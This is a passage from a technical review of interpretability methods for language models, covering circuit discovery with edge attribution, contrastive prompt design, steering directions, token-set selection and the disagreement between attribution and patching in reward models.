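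A model succeeds on a pair if the metric is positive for the clean prompt and negative for the corrupted one. The four models succeeded on 45% to 50% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected if the signs were random. A model can fail on a pair even if the verb affects its output. For example, if the metric is 3 after one verb and 0.5 after the other, the model favours people in both cases, but less strongly in the second. Punzo and colleagues discarded all the failures, so their circuits describe only the cases in which the metric changes sign. For each model, they used 500 pairs with a clear difference for discovery and the remaining 3,800 or more for testing.

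### The circuit and its tests

Punzo and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG, which averages gradients over mixtures of the clean and corrupted prompts. They merged all connections between the same two components into one edge and summed their absolute scores. The circuit is the smallest set of top-ranked edges they tried that reached a faithfulness of 0.85. To measure faithfulness, which tests whether the circuit is sufficient, they ran the model on the corrupted prompt, gave the circuit's edges their clean values, and calculated how much of the output difference between the two prompts this restored.

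To test necessity, they ran the model on the clean prompt but set the 20 highest-ranked edges to their corrupted values. They compared the resulting damage with the damage from doing the same to other sets of 20 edges, drawn from those ranked 21 to 200.

| Model | Edges in circuit | Faithfulness of circuit | Faithfulness without top 20 edges | Without the most damaging other 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
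| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.86 | 0.014 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.92 | 0.031 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.88 | 0.056 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.58 |

These circuits are large. In GPT-2 small, the circuit includes 109 of the 158 nodes (the heads, the MLPs, the input and the output). Qwen's circuit has only 1.74% of the model's edges, compared with 7% to 13% for the others, but it still has more than twice as many edges as Gemma's circuit.

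Random sets of edges of the same size recovered almost none of the behaviour, 86 to 94 percentage points less than the discovered circuits. This is an easy baseline to beat, since a path from the verb to the output works only if the set includes every edge on it. Stability across samples is more informative. Three discovery runs on different samples gave circuits with an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 (shared edges divided by the number of edges in either circuit). When Punzo and colleagues gave all four models the same 3,076 pairs, the overlap with the original circuits was 0.70 to 0.91. However, all these samples and the test pairs recombine the same words, with at most 100 verbs of each kind, so the results don't establish that the circuits would work for new verbs. The paper recommends test sets that share no words with the discovery set.

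The necessity result may show only that the top 20 edges are needed for using the verb at all. The prompts in a pair differ by one token, so the whole difference between them enters the model as one vector, the difference between the two verbs' embeddings. The edge from the embedding to the first MLP is among the most important in the circuit. If the few edges that bring the verb into the model carry corrupted values, the later layers process the wrong verb, and the preference will collapse however they handle animacy. Ablating the same edges on a task that depends on some other property of the verb would help to settle this, but the study has no such test.

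Punzo and colleagues also deleted the top 20 edges and searched the rest of the model for a backup circuit. The best one had a faithfulness of 0.056. This result adds little to the necessity test, in which all the remaining edges together scored no more than 0.056.

### Transfer to other prompts and answers

The next test was whether the circuits would work on related tasks. One variant took its prompts from BLiMP, a standard collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar, with prefixes such as "Amanda was respected by some". Another kept the original prompts but replaced the nouns with names, using people in one set and places, organizations, products and works in the other. Names don't follow "the", so these prompts end at "by". A third variant changed both the prompts and the answers. The table lists the full model's accuracy first, then the circuit's.

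| Model | New prompts | New answers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.85 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.89 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.94 / 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.92 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.83 | 0.84 / 0.47 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.84 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.79 | 0.94 / 0.52 |

The full models score 1.00 on the new answers because Punzo and colleagues again kept only the pairs on which each model succeeds. Faithfulness on this variant ranges from 0.53 in GPT-2 small to 0.91 in Llama. Punzo and colleagues also report faithfulness for the two BLiMP variants, but the values are identical to those on the original task. BLiMP's prefixes lack the corrupted partners needed to calculate new values, so accuracy is the only usable measure for these variants.

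Even the accuracy is hard to interpret. Every BLiMP prefix calls for a person, so a circuit that always favoured people would score 1.00 without using the verb. The accuracy of GPT-2's circuit fell from 0.95 to 0.05 when the answers changed, although the verbs were the same. A circuit that had only lost the ability to distinguish verbs should score near 0.5. A score of 0.05 looks more as if the circuit's overall preference shifted from people to things. This would not be surprising, because the discovery method selects components that explain the difference between two verbs and need not include those that set the average preference.

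Rerunning the discovery on the new answers gave circuits with a faithfulness of at least 0.88. Between 63% and 94% of their edges were also in the original circuits. The models therefore seem to reuse much of the same structure for nouns and names, though the ranking of the edges depends on which answers the researcher measures.

### Separation, direct contribution and causal role

In all four models, the first MLP had or tied for the highest total edge score of any MLP. To find out what it does, Punzo and colleagues looked at the verb's residual stream before the first layer. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Along the first two directions, animate and inanimate verbs formed clearly separate groups in every model.

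Before the first layer, the residual stream contains only the embedding. This separation is therefore the Δ*e* term in the sum for the residual stream, and no component, including the first MLP, can have caused it. A verb has the same embedding in every sentence of this template, so the thousands of prompts give at most 100 distinct points per group.

The separation also may not represent animacy. Most of the inanimate verbs in the paper's examples describe damage ("crushed", "shattered", "flooded"), while most of the animate ones do not ("inspected", "designed", "reviewed"), so a direction for harm might separate the two groups almost as well. Even if the direction represents animacy, later layers might not use it.

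When Punzo and colleagues measured direct contributions to the metric, the first MLP contributed little, and the largest contributions came mostly from later MLPs. They conclude that the first MLP prepares or passes on information that later components turn into a preference. Its small direct contribution is less surprising given the token positions. The model computes its answer at the final "the", two tokens after the verb. The first MLP's output at the verb can reach the answer only if later attention heads move it, so its direct contribution is exactly zero. The first MLP can contribute directly only through its output at the final "the". That word is the same in both prompts, so the MLP's input there differs only by what the first layer's attention heads have brought from the verb. The same limit applies to the duplicate-token heads in the indirect object circuit.

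The heads that move the information attend to nearly the same places in both prompts, so the main change is in the content they copy. The route is clearest in Llama, where "by" attends strongly to the verb in heads 1.3 and 3.18, and the final "the" attends mostly to "by" in head 27.13. Gemma has the first step but no clear second one, and the pattern is weak in Qwen.

Dividing the final logit difference among components would therefore have put the later MLPs at the top and the first MLP near the bottom. Looking for the earliest separation would have led to the embedding, which isn't a component. Only edge scores and ablation showed that the answer depends on the first MLP. But the ablation exchanged everything about one verb for everything about another. To test animacy itself, one could exchange only the part of the embedding along the line between the two groups' means. The study doesn't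 include this experiment, and its authors call their account of what the components do preliminary.

### What a pair of prompts has to match

Animacy may be confused with harm here, which shows how hard it is to change only one property. Averaging over many verb pairs removes the quirks of individual words, but not a property that most of one group shares. A better-balanced set would include harmless inanimate verbs, such as "warmed", and harmful animate ones, such as "robbed".

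Sometimes a researcher has to change two words to keep a relation constant. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) does this for subject-verb agreement in sentences with an attractor, a second noun that could mislead the model about the verb's number. In "The keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural and the attractor is singular. Changing only the subject gives "The key to the cabinet", which removes this conflict, so the activation difference would also reflect the components that deal with it. The paper therefore also changes the attractor's number, giving "The key to the cabinets".

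Other corrupted prompts are deliberately less precise. For arithmetic, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses an unrelated problem with the same form and token length. Attribution then picks up any component that depends on the numbers, even if it takes no part in the addition. For looking up an item in a list, the paper keeps the list and changes only the item in the question, which isolates the lookup much better.

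The two prompts must also have the same number of tokens, because attribution subtracts activations position by position. If the corrupted verb had two tokens, its second token would line up with "by" in the clean prompt, and every later word would be off by one position. By default, CircuitKIT, Seth and colleagues' software library for circuit discovery, discards pairs that don't line up, but it can instead add neutral tokens to the corrupted question. The animacy study discarded 42% of its plausible pairs because it required single-token words in all four models. *Circuit Condensation* generates separate prompts for each model's tokenizer, so the words don't have to suit every model at once.

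Finally, the change has to come before the answer and alter it. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its corrupted prompts so that the model should choose a different token at the step under study. BLiMP's own sentence pairs don't meet this requirement. In the pair "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" and "Amanda was respected by some picture", the final noun is the answer, so the prompt has to stop before it. The two prompts are then identical, so every activation difference and every attribution score is zero.

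### Why a paraphrase leaves nothing to attribute

When a user has only clean prompts, CircuitKIT can write the corrupted ones. Three of its strategies are meant to change the answer:

- Entity swap replaces a name with another of the same type, such as one country with another.
- Token swap replaces a word with a single-token word of the same part of speech.
- Role swap reverses who does what to whom.

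Two others leave the answer unchanged. Paraphrase rewords the prompt, and distractor adds an irrelevant sentence. Seth and colleagues provide them to test a circuit after it has been discovered, since a circuit that explains the behaviour should still work when only the wording changes.

Suppose a researcher used a paraphrase for discovery, with "The capital of France is" as the clean prompt and "France's capital city is" as the corrupted one. The usual metric is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the corrupted answer. Both answers are "Paris", so the metric is zero whatever the model does. Its gradient is therefore also zero, and so is every component's score.

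The researcher could choose "Rome" as the second answer instead. The scores would no longer all be zero, because changing the wording changes the activations. But the model gives "Paris" about the same advantage over "Rome" after both prompts, so the effects of these activation changes must roughly cancel. A component with a high score would probably be responding to the wording and might have nothing to do with recalling capitals.

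The faithfulness score is also unreliable here, because its denominator is the difference between the clean and corrupted results. If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and 2.9 on the paraphrase, a circuit that gives 2.95 has a faithfulness of 0.5, and one that gives 2.8 has a faithfulness of −1. CircuitKIT reports the score as invalid when the clean and corrupted results are too close.

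An automatic entity swap can fail in the same way if it changes the wrong name. Replacing "Anna" in "Anna asked for the capital of France, which is" does not change the answer. CircuitKIT therefore grades a dataset before circuit discovery, checking among other things that the model usually answers correctly, that each answer is one token, and that the logit difference gives a usable signal.

### Aligning prompts of different lengths

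Most text doesn't come in equal-length prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score replies, compares replies of different lengths by cutting the saved activations to fit and copying them position by position. But after the shared question, the fifth word of one reply may be unrelated to the fifth word of the other.

A similar problem arises when researchers average over examples, even if the two prompts in each pair match perfectly. The subject may be the second token in one example and the second and third in another. EAP usually avoids the problem by summing each edge's scores over all positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors that this summing causes. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its total is 0, and it ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. An edge that scores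 2 at one position and 0 at the other also ranks below one that scores 1.5 at both, even though the first has the largest effect at a single position.

They measured both errors on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Allowing scores to cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when using the same ranking method on different samples of the data. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

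Their remedy, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), treats each component as a separate node at each position. It scores edges within a position with EAP's formula. Edges between positions exist only through attention, and to score them PEAP replaces a single query, key or value with its corrupted version, recalculates the head's output exactly, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient. Recalculating the attention avoids the errors from saturated attention that AtP\* also corrects.

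Haklay and colleagues combine examples of different lengths by dividing every prompt into the same sequence of labelled spans, which they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject span is "war", while in another prompt it would be the two words "Black Plague". PEAP adds up the scores within each span, then averages them over the examples. The prompts in each pair still have to match token by token, because PEAP subtracts their activations before it groups the scores into spans.

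A language model can write the schema and apply it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced usable divisions for at least 92% of prompts in the best of three runs. Its schemas worked better when it also had data on which tokens most influenced the model under study. In the Greater-Than task, for example, the last two digits of the starting year determine which answers are correct. Claude separated those digits from the first two, as the human-designed schema does, when it had the token-influence data. Otherwise it put all four in one span, and small circuits were less faithful.

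Haklay and colleagues tested PEAP on Greater-Than, the indirect object task, and a gender bias test in which the model decides which of two professions a pronoun refers to. They measured how often a circuit's top token matched the full model's. In both GPT-2 small and Llama 3 8B, position-aware circuits reached high agreement with far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position, and on Greater-Than the difference was several orders of magnitude. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, because a circuit that ignores position has to include each of its edges at every position, whether or not it is needed there. But position-aware circuits are also easier to interpret, since they show where each edge matters.

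Schemas require the spans to come in the same order in every example. The indirect object data contains sentences that begin "When Mary and John" and others that begin "When John and Mary", with "Mary" as the answer in both, so Haklay and colleagues had to split it into two datasets and find a circuit for each. The words in the animacy prompts always come in the same order, and the patient and verb are always single tokens, so PEAP could run on them without a schema. It would show directly whether the first MLP matters at the verb, as the direct contributions suggest.

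## Token sets chosen in representation space

A list of animate and inanimate verbs contains only the verbs its compilers thought of, and the two sets may differ in harm as well as animacy. The model's activations can also be used to define or refine the sets. Most studies that use activations still sort their examples by a label and use the activations only to find the direction that separates the groups. A few also correct that direction for a second property. Studies rarely choose the tokens themselves by where their activations lie.

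### Difference-of-means directions

The simplest direction between two sets runs from the mean activation of one to the mean of the other. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, computed it for maths problems that a model solves and problems that it gets wrong. They told each model to answer directly, without showing its working, and graded the answers. They also recorded every attention head's activation at the last token of the prompt. If head *c* has mean activation μ₊ on the solved problems and μ₋ on the others, its direction and spread are

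$$\theta_c = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert} \qquad\qquad \sigma_c = \text{std}(a_c \cdot \theta_c)$$

where *a_c* is the head's activation on a single problem. Steering adds a multiple of σ*_c*θ*_c* to the head's activation, so that the same multiple means the same number of standard deviations in every head.

To rank the heads, Dutta and colleagues needed a target direction in the residual stream. They compared how often each token begins a correct answer (*p*₊) and an incorrect one (*p*₋), and mapped the difference back through the output matrix *W_U*:

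$$u = W_U^{\top}(p_+ - p_-) \qquad\qquad s_c = u \cdot W_c\,\sigma_c\,\theta_c$$

Here *W_c* is the head's own output matrix. The score has the same form as a component's share of a difference, except that it uses the spread instead of the gap between the means. Suppose head A's means differ by 0.2 and its spread is 2, while head B's means differ by 1 and its spread is 1, and one unit along either head's direction adds 0.5 along the target. A's share of the difference is 0.1 and B's is 0.5, but A's score is 1 and B's is 0.5, so A ranks first. The score predicts how far steering a head would move the output, which can differ from how much the head contributes to the existing difference.

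The scores were close to zero in the first two-thirds of each model and rose sharply over the last few layers. After trials on 300 development problems, Dutta and colleagues chose the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and the last two layers of Qwen3 4B. These results are weak evidence about where the models solve problems, because the score counts only direct contributions to the output, which favours late heads, and every range of layers they tried ended at the last layer.

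Their tests of the chosen heads are more informative. They steered the eight highest-scoring heads and compared the result with several alternatives on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems that they had not used to fit the directions.

| Edit to Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| Eight selected heads, fitted direction | 45.0% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers, fitted direction | 41.1% |
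| Eight selected heads, random direction of the same size | 39.7% |
| Eight heads that reveal correctness best | 23.6% |

The last row uses an older method, which picks the heads whose activations best predict whether the answer will be right. Most heads carry some of this information, but steering the most predictive ones made performance much worse. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, steering raised Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 82.9%, and steering just one head raised it to 75.1%. Reversing the direction lowered accuracy to 46.8%.

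So the heads and the direction both matter, but it is less clear what the direction represents. In the example that Dutta and colleagues plot, correct answers mostly begin with "To" and incorrect ones with a dollar sign. "To" usually opens a worked solution, as in "To find the total", so a head scores highly if it makes the model start explaining, and a model that explains its steps gets more problems right. Dutta and colleagues do not report a run in which every answer began with "To", which would show how much of the gain comes from starting with an explanation.

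The two groups of problems also differ in difficulty as well as outcome. For the larger datasets, Dutta and colleagues used 800 problems from each group, which balances only the group sizes. The activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has answered, so the direction may partly separate easy questions from hard ones.

### Subtracting a confounded direction

If a researcher knows of a second property that differs between the sets, one remedy is to remove its direction. Saurez and colleagues targeted the direction between two answers. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) instead wanted the direction that separates two tasks, and the answer was the unwanted property. They gave models three facts about a graph: whether there is an edge from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. In one task, the model had to say whether the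 path from A through B to C exists, and in the other, whether the direct edge from A to C exists.

Over the eight possible graphs, the right answer is "true" twice for the path question and four times for the direct edge. A plain difference between the task means would therefore contain a quarter of the difference between "true" and "false". Mohapatra and Bassett first took the task difference separately for each answer and averaged the two, which gives a vector *r*. They then removed whatever part of *r* still lay along the unit vector *â* from the mean of all "false" prompts to the mean of all "true" ones:

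$$u = \frac{r - (r \cdot \hat{a})\,\hat{a}}{\lVert r - (r \cdot \hat{a})\,\hat{a} \rVert}$$

In a two-dimensional example, the difference between the answers is (3, 4) and the task difference is (2, 1). Scaled to length one, the answer direction is (0.6, 0.8). Its dot product with the task difference is 2, so the part to remove is (1.2, 1.6). That leaves (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the answer direction and already has length one. Moving an activation by the uncorrected (2, 1) would push it 2 units towards "true", while moving it along (0.8, −0.6) leaves its position on the answer direction unchanged.

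This guarantees only that the average "true" prompt and the average "false" prompt have the same value along the corrected direction. Suppose the difference between the answers is (3.8, 3.4) in one task and (2.2, 4.6) in the other. The average difference is (3, 4), as before, so the correction is the same. But along (0.8, −0.6), "true" is 1 above "false" in the first task and 1 below it in the second, so the corrected direction still separates the two answers within each task. Values along this direction can also carry information about the answer when the averages are equal. If "true" prompts have values of 2 and −2 in equal numbers and "false" prompts have values near zero, a neuron that responds to large positive values could still distinguish many "true" prompts from "false" ones. Mohapatra and Bassett acknowledge that other kinds of information about the answer can remain.

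The correction can also remove too much. In the example, it removes four-fifths of the squared length of the task difference. If the model represents the task partly along the answer direction, the correction would remove that part too.

In another experiment, Mohapatra and Bassett avoided the problem by choosing the prompts differently. They contrasted the instructions to read fact 1 and to read fact 2, and computed the mean difference only from graphs in which both facts are present or both are absent. The right answer is then the same under both instructions, so there is no answer difference to subtract. They added the resulting vectors to the residual stream before layer 12 of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 14B, from the instruction to the end of the prompt, and subtracted them to switch in the other direction. Both models then answered as if the instruction had named the other fact, switching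 their answers on all 512 prompts where the two facts call for different answers and keeping the correct answer on all 512 where they don't. Random edits of the same size changed none of the answers.

Such a choice seems preferable to subtraction where it is possible, because it removes the difference in correct answers itself, whatever form that information takes in the activations. But it requires the researcher to have thought of the confound and to have enough examples in which the unwanted property stays the same.

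### Tokens that resemble a reference token

Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, come closest to choosing a token set purely in representation space. An attention sink is a token that attracts a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. The usual one is the marker at the start of the text. Wong and colleagues noticed other tokens that become sinks only in the middle layers, and that these point in nearly the same direction as the start marker. This gave them a quick way to collect more of them:

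1. Run the model on long solutions to competition maths problems.
2. At each layer, compare every token's residual stream with that of the start marker, and keep the tokens whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.95. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
3. Take other tokens with little meaning as the contrasting set.
4. Follow both sets back through the earlier layers to see where they separate.

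In DeepSeek-14B, many of these sinks appear at layer 22. Wong and colleagues followed 75 such tokens through that layer. The input to its MLP had little similarity to the start marker, but its output was almost perfectly aligned with the marker. To see what the MLP responds to, they collected its inputs at 250 sink tokens and found the few directions along which those inputs vary most. When they fed these directions to the MLP one at a time, it turned them into the sink direction.

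The two sets had already formed separate clusters by layer 19, and both attention and MLPs contributed to the separation. So although the layer-22 MLP produces the sinks, earlier components largely determine which tokens it acts on. Attribution at layer 22 alone would have identified the MLP but missed these earlier components. To isolate their contributions, Wong and colleagues used a form of mean ablation, replacing component outputs at the future sinks with the average output at the contrasting tokens.

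### Points around a single activation

Instead of collecting similar tokens, a researcher can generate points around one activation. Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, score a neuron by how much it affects an MLP's behaviour in such a neighbourhood. They summarize that behaviour with the Jacobian, which records how fast each entry of the output changes with each entry of the input. Adding up its rows gives a single vector, the centroid *m*(*x*). The score of neuron *i* over a set of points *N* is

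$$s_i = \frac{1}{\lvert N \rvert} \sum_{x \in N} \frac{\lVert m(x) - m_{-i}(x) \rVert}{\lVert m(x) \rVert}$$

where *m*₋ᵢ is the centroid after a change to that neuron.

Walker and colleagues tested the score on a neuron that Clement and Joseph had already found in GPT-2 Large by patching every neuron in a layer. The neuron is in the MLP of layer 31 and makes the model predict "an". They used a prompt that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked" and sampled 256 points within a distance of 0.25 of the last token's vector at that layer. The "an" neuron scored at about the 99.8th percentile, so roughly ten of the layer's 5,120 neurons scored as high or higher. Its rank was stable when they changed the distance, and resampling the points changed the scores little.

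This is a narrower success than it may seem. The layer and the neuron were known in advance, and there was only one prompt. The score also has no contrast, since nothing in it refers to "an" or "a". For an MLP on its own, deleting neuron *i* changes the centroid by

$$\Big(\sum_k w^{\text{out}}_{i,k}\Big)\,\varphi'(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot x)\;w^{\text{in}}_i$$

where *w*ⁱⁿ and *w*ᵒᵘᵗ are the neuron's input and output vectors and φ′ is the slope of its activation function. The output vector enters only through the sum of its entries. A neuron whose output entries sum to zero would score zero, however strongly it promotes "an". Worse, GPT-2 subtracts the average entry from the residual stream before any later component reads it, so this sum is exactly the part of the neuron's output that later components never receive. The "an" neuron may rank highly for other reasons, such as large input weights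 or a steep slope on this prompt.

The formula works on any collection of points, so one could score neurons on two token sets and compare the results. Walker and colleagues do not try this in a language model. A random point in the neighbourhood of an activation may be one that no text produces, and using real tokens would avoid this weakness too.

### Positive and negative probe sets

After another method has found a candidate, sets of tokens can also test what it responds to. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, split each of GPT-2 small's weight matrices into 6,144 pieces. Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output, and a gate switches it on or off at every token. Cao and colleagues used attribution patching on the indirect object task to find important pieces, then guessed each one's role from the text on which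 it was active.

One piece in the output matrix of induction head 5.5 seemed to signal that a sequence was repeating. To check this, they generated 60 random tokens, repeated the sequence once, and did the same for three more prompts. The 240 tokens in the second copies formed the positive set *P*, and the 240 in the first copies formed the negative set *N*. A piece's score is

$$\frac{1}{\lvert P \rvert}\sum_{t \in P} \lvert e_t \rvert \;-\; \frac{1}{\lvert N \rvert}\sum_{t \in N} \lvert e_t \rvert$$

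where *e_t* is the size and sign of what the piece writes at token *t*. The piece ranked fifth among those that read at least a quarter of their input from head 5.5. Because the formula takes absolute values, it would miss a piece that writes +2 on every repeated token and −2 on every new one.

The main strength of this test is that the two sets are chosen without using activations. The hypothesis about the piece came from sentences about Mary and John, while the test used random tokens. Both sets also contain the same tokens, so word frequency cannot explain the result. Position could explain it, because every positive token comes 60 places after its negative partner, and a piece that grows more active later in the text would also score well.

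A piece could also score high just by detecting repeated tokens. Cao and colleagues therefore ran a second probe in which the other half of the prompt contained the same tokens in shuffled order, so each token has occurred before but the order no longer predicts it. A piece in duplicate-token head 3.0 ranked first on this probe, which fits the role Wang and colleagues gave the head.

A third probe separates the effect of repetition from the effect of names. The prompts mix names with common nouns, and the score is the increase in activity when a name is repeated minus the increase when a noun is repeated. The following activity levels are invented for illustration.

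| What the piece detects | New name | Repeated name | New noun | Repeated noun | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any name | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Any repetition | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Repeated names | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

This also removes the effect of position if position affects names and nouns equally. Cao and colleagues applied the probe to two pieces that feed S-inhibition head 8.6. One scored highly on both random mixtures and six short passages of ordinary prose. The other scored highly only on the prose, which supports their interpretation less well because names and nouns play different roles in a natural sentence even when both occur twice.

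### Circular selection

Token sets chosen because they differ along a direction will differ along it even if the direction means nothing. For example, a large sample of tokens can be sorted by their projections on a random direction in the residual stream. If the projections follow a normal distribution, the means of the top and bottom tenths will be about 3.5 standard deviations apart.

Attribution would then divide this gap among the components, and some would have to rank highest because the shares always add up to the total. If the components' outputs are independent and normally distributed, each component's share is proportional to the variance of its output along the direction. A head with a variance of 4 gets four times the share of a head with a variance of 1. The ranking would look like a circuit but would only list the components whose outputs vary most along an arbitrary direction.

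A milder version occurs even when the labels are unrelated to the activations, because a difference of means always fits the examples it was computed from slightly too well. Suppose a head has 128 dimensions and contains only independent noise. With 800 examples in each group, the fitted direction would separate the group means by about 0.57 standard deviations on those examples, but the expected gap on new examples is zero.

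Held-out examples therefore solve the milder problem. Dutta and colleagues fitted directions on one set of problems, chose the layers and steering strength on a second, and reported accuracy on a third. Mohapatra and Bassett shortlisted heads by how well they separate true from false answers. They fitted each direction on three groups of invented node names and measured the separation on a fourth.

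Testing on held-out tokens does not help if the same activation measurement is used to select them. Even along a random direction, new tokens chosen from the top and bottom would be as far apart as the original ones. The conclusion therefore has to be about something that the selection rule does not already determine.

| Study | How examples enter a set | What follows by construction | What could have turned out otherwise |
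|---|---|---|---|
| Dutta and colleagues | The model answers correctly or not | The fitted means differ along the direction | Steering helps on new problems |
| Mohapatra and Bassett | The instruction names one fact or another | The correct answers match in the reference prompts | The edit switches answers on new prompts |
| Wong and colleagues | Similarity to the start marker | The sinks align with the marker once selected | The sets separate three layers earlier |
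| Walker and colleagues | Distance from one activation | The points resemble each other | A known neuron ranks near the top |
| Cao and colleagues | First or second copy of a sequence | Both sets contain the same tokens | A piece found on names responds to repetition |

Random splits show how large a result chance would produce. The researcher shuffles the labels, or divides the tokens into random groups of the same sizes, and repeats the whole analysis, including any step that selects components. This control is especially important with clustering, which returns groups whether or not the data contain any. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* groups whole examples by their attribution scores and includes such a control. In a mixture of two tasks, circuits from its clusters were faithful on one task and close to useless on the other, while circuits from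 random groups were about equally faithful on both tasks.

A random split does not reveal confounds, however. A cluster made up mostly of rare words or of tokens near the start of the text will beat any random grouping for that reason alone. Position is a particular danger because activations at the first token are very large. Activations as large as those in Tuomi's experiment would nearly double a set's average activation size if first tokens made up just 5% of it. To avoid these confounds, a researcher can pair each token in one set with a token of similar frequency and position in the other, or compare the sets separately within bands of both. Wong and colleagues' choice of other uninformative tokens controls for how much meaning the tokens carry, but does not by itself equalize their frequency or position.

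### Separation and use

As with the verb embeddings, the model may not use a separation even if it is clean on new, well-matched tokens. Walker and colleagues prove a simple version of this for networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. A later layer can map two groups to the same output even when they are perfectly separable at an earlier layer. They also trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in ten colours. When the colours were random, and so didn't help to recognize the clothes, a linear classifier could still predict the colour from the activations.

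In a language model, nearly every component may separate the sets. Mohapatra and Bassett switched the task inside Gemma and measured how far each head switched from responding to one fact to responding to the other, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch). The median head in the last third of the layers they examined scored 0.93. One of their selected heads, in layer 32, switched almost completely from fact 1 to fact 2, yet restoring its original output while leaving the rest of the edit in place undid only 1.6% of the change in the answer. A token set based on this head's activations would have separated the two tasks almost perfectly, but that separation would have been very weak evidence of the head's importance. The small effect does not prove that the head is irrelevant, since many others carry the same information.

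*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same reasoning to groups of heads. It clusters heads that tend to be active together, then tests each cluster by setting the outputs of the whole group to zero and comparing the damage with that from random groups of the same size. A cluster counts as a circuit only if zeroing it raises the loss, and lowers the accuracy and the correct token's logit, by more than the random groups can explain. At one point in training, heads that attend to the previous token showed a sharp attention pattern but failed this test. In two models, heads that attend to the start marker were already important to the model about two billion training tokens before their attention pattern appeared.

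## Three cases where attribution and intervention disagree

Three studies from 2026 compared attribution scores with the results of interventions and found that the two can identify different components. None of the studies used the linear estimate behind attribution patching, so their disagreements must have other causes.

### Late and early layers in reward models

A reward model takes a question and a reply as input and gives the reply a single score. Developers use these scores to train chat models towards replies that people prefer. A typical reward model is a language model with one vector *w* in place of the output matrix. Its score is the dot product of *w* with the final residual stream at the last token, plus a constant *b*. Because the stream is a sum, the score splits into contributions:

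$$r = b + w \cdot e + \sum_{\ell} \left( w \cdot a_\ell + w \cdot m_\ell \right)$$

where *a_ℓ* and *m_ℓ* are the outputs of the attention layer and the MLP in layer ℓ, with the final rescaling held fixed. This is direct logit difference attribution, except that the model itself supplies the target direction.

*reward-lens* applied this formula to two 8-billion-parameter reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. Each has 32 layers and therefore 64 components, counting each attention layer as one. The test data were pairs of replies to the same question, with one reply preferred over the other. The last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category the paper lists.

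Each component was then patched in turn. The model was run on the preferred reply with that component's output replaced by its value on the other reply, and the change in the score was measured. The table gives the rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its patching effect.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
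| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

On the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last three MLPs had the largest contributions, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but almost no patching effect. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention layer (6.09).

Early components write much of their output at earlier words, where it makes no direct contribution to the score, as with the first MLP in the animacy circuits. Their patching effects are high because patching replaces their output at every position, so it measures how necessary the output at those earlier words is.

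Even so, 30.31 is a suspiciously large effect. Skywork's scores for the two replies in a helpfulness pair differ by 6.4 points on average, so the patch changed the score far more than replacing a typical good reply with a typical bad one would. After the patch, the first MLP's output corresponds to the words of one reply while the embeddings correspond to the words of the other. The resulting score may mostly reflect this mismatch.

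The low patching effects of late MLPs are harder to explain. According to the paper, parallel paths compensate when a late MLP is patched. This is possible for the second-last and third-last MLPs, since later components can partly compensate for them. But only the rescaling and the vector *w* come after the last MLP, so no component can compensate for it. Patching it at the last token should change the score by almost exactly the difference between its contributions to the two replies.

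There are two more plausible explanations. First, the 5.60 may be the MLP's contribution to a single reply. If the MLP adds about 5.60 to the other reply as well, swapping the two outputs changes nothing, as with head B in the two-dimensional example. Second, the replies may differ in length. The library cuts the saved activations to fit, so if the preferred reply is longer, the copied values run out before its last token. The last MLP affects the score only at that token, so its measured effect would be zero whatever it contributes.

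The patching results also come from a very small sample, one pair in each of three categories, while the attribution results cover about 695 pairs per model. Patching all 64 components took about half an hour per pair, compared with ten seconds for attribution. Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, and all three are negative, but the significance tests treat the 64 components as the sample, so they don't show that the same correlation would appear on another pair of replies. ArmoRM combines 19 separate scores with weights that depend on the prompt, but the default direction in *reward-lens* is the plain average of the 19 directions, so the contributions along it don't add up to ArmoRM's actual score.

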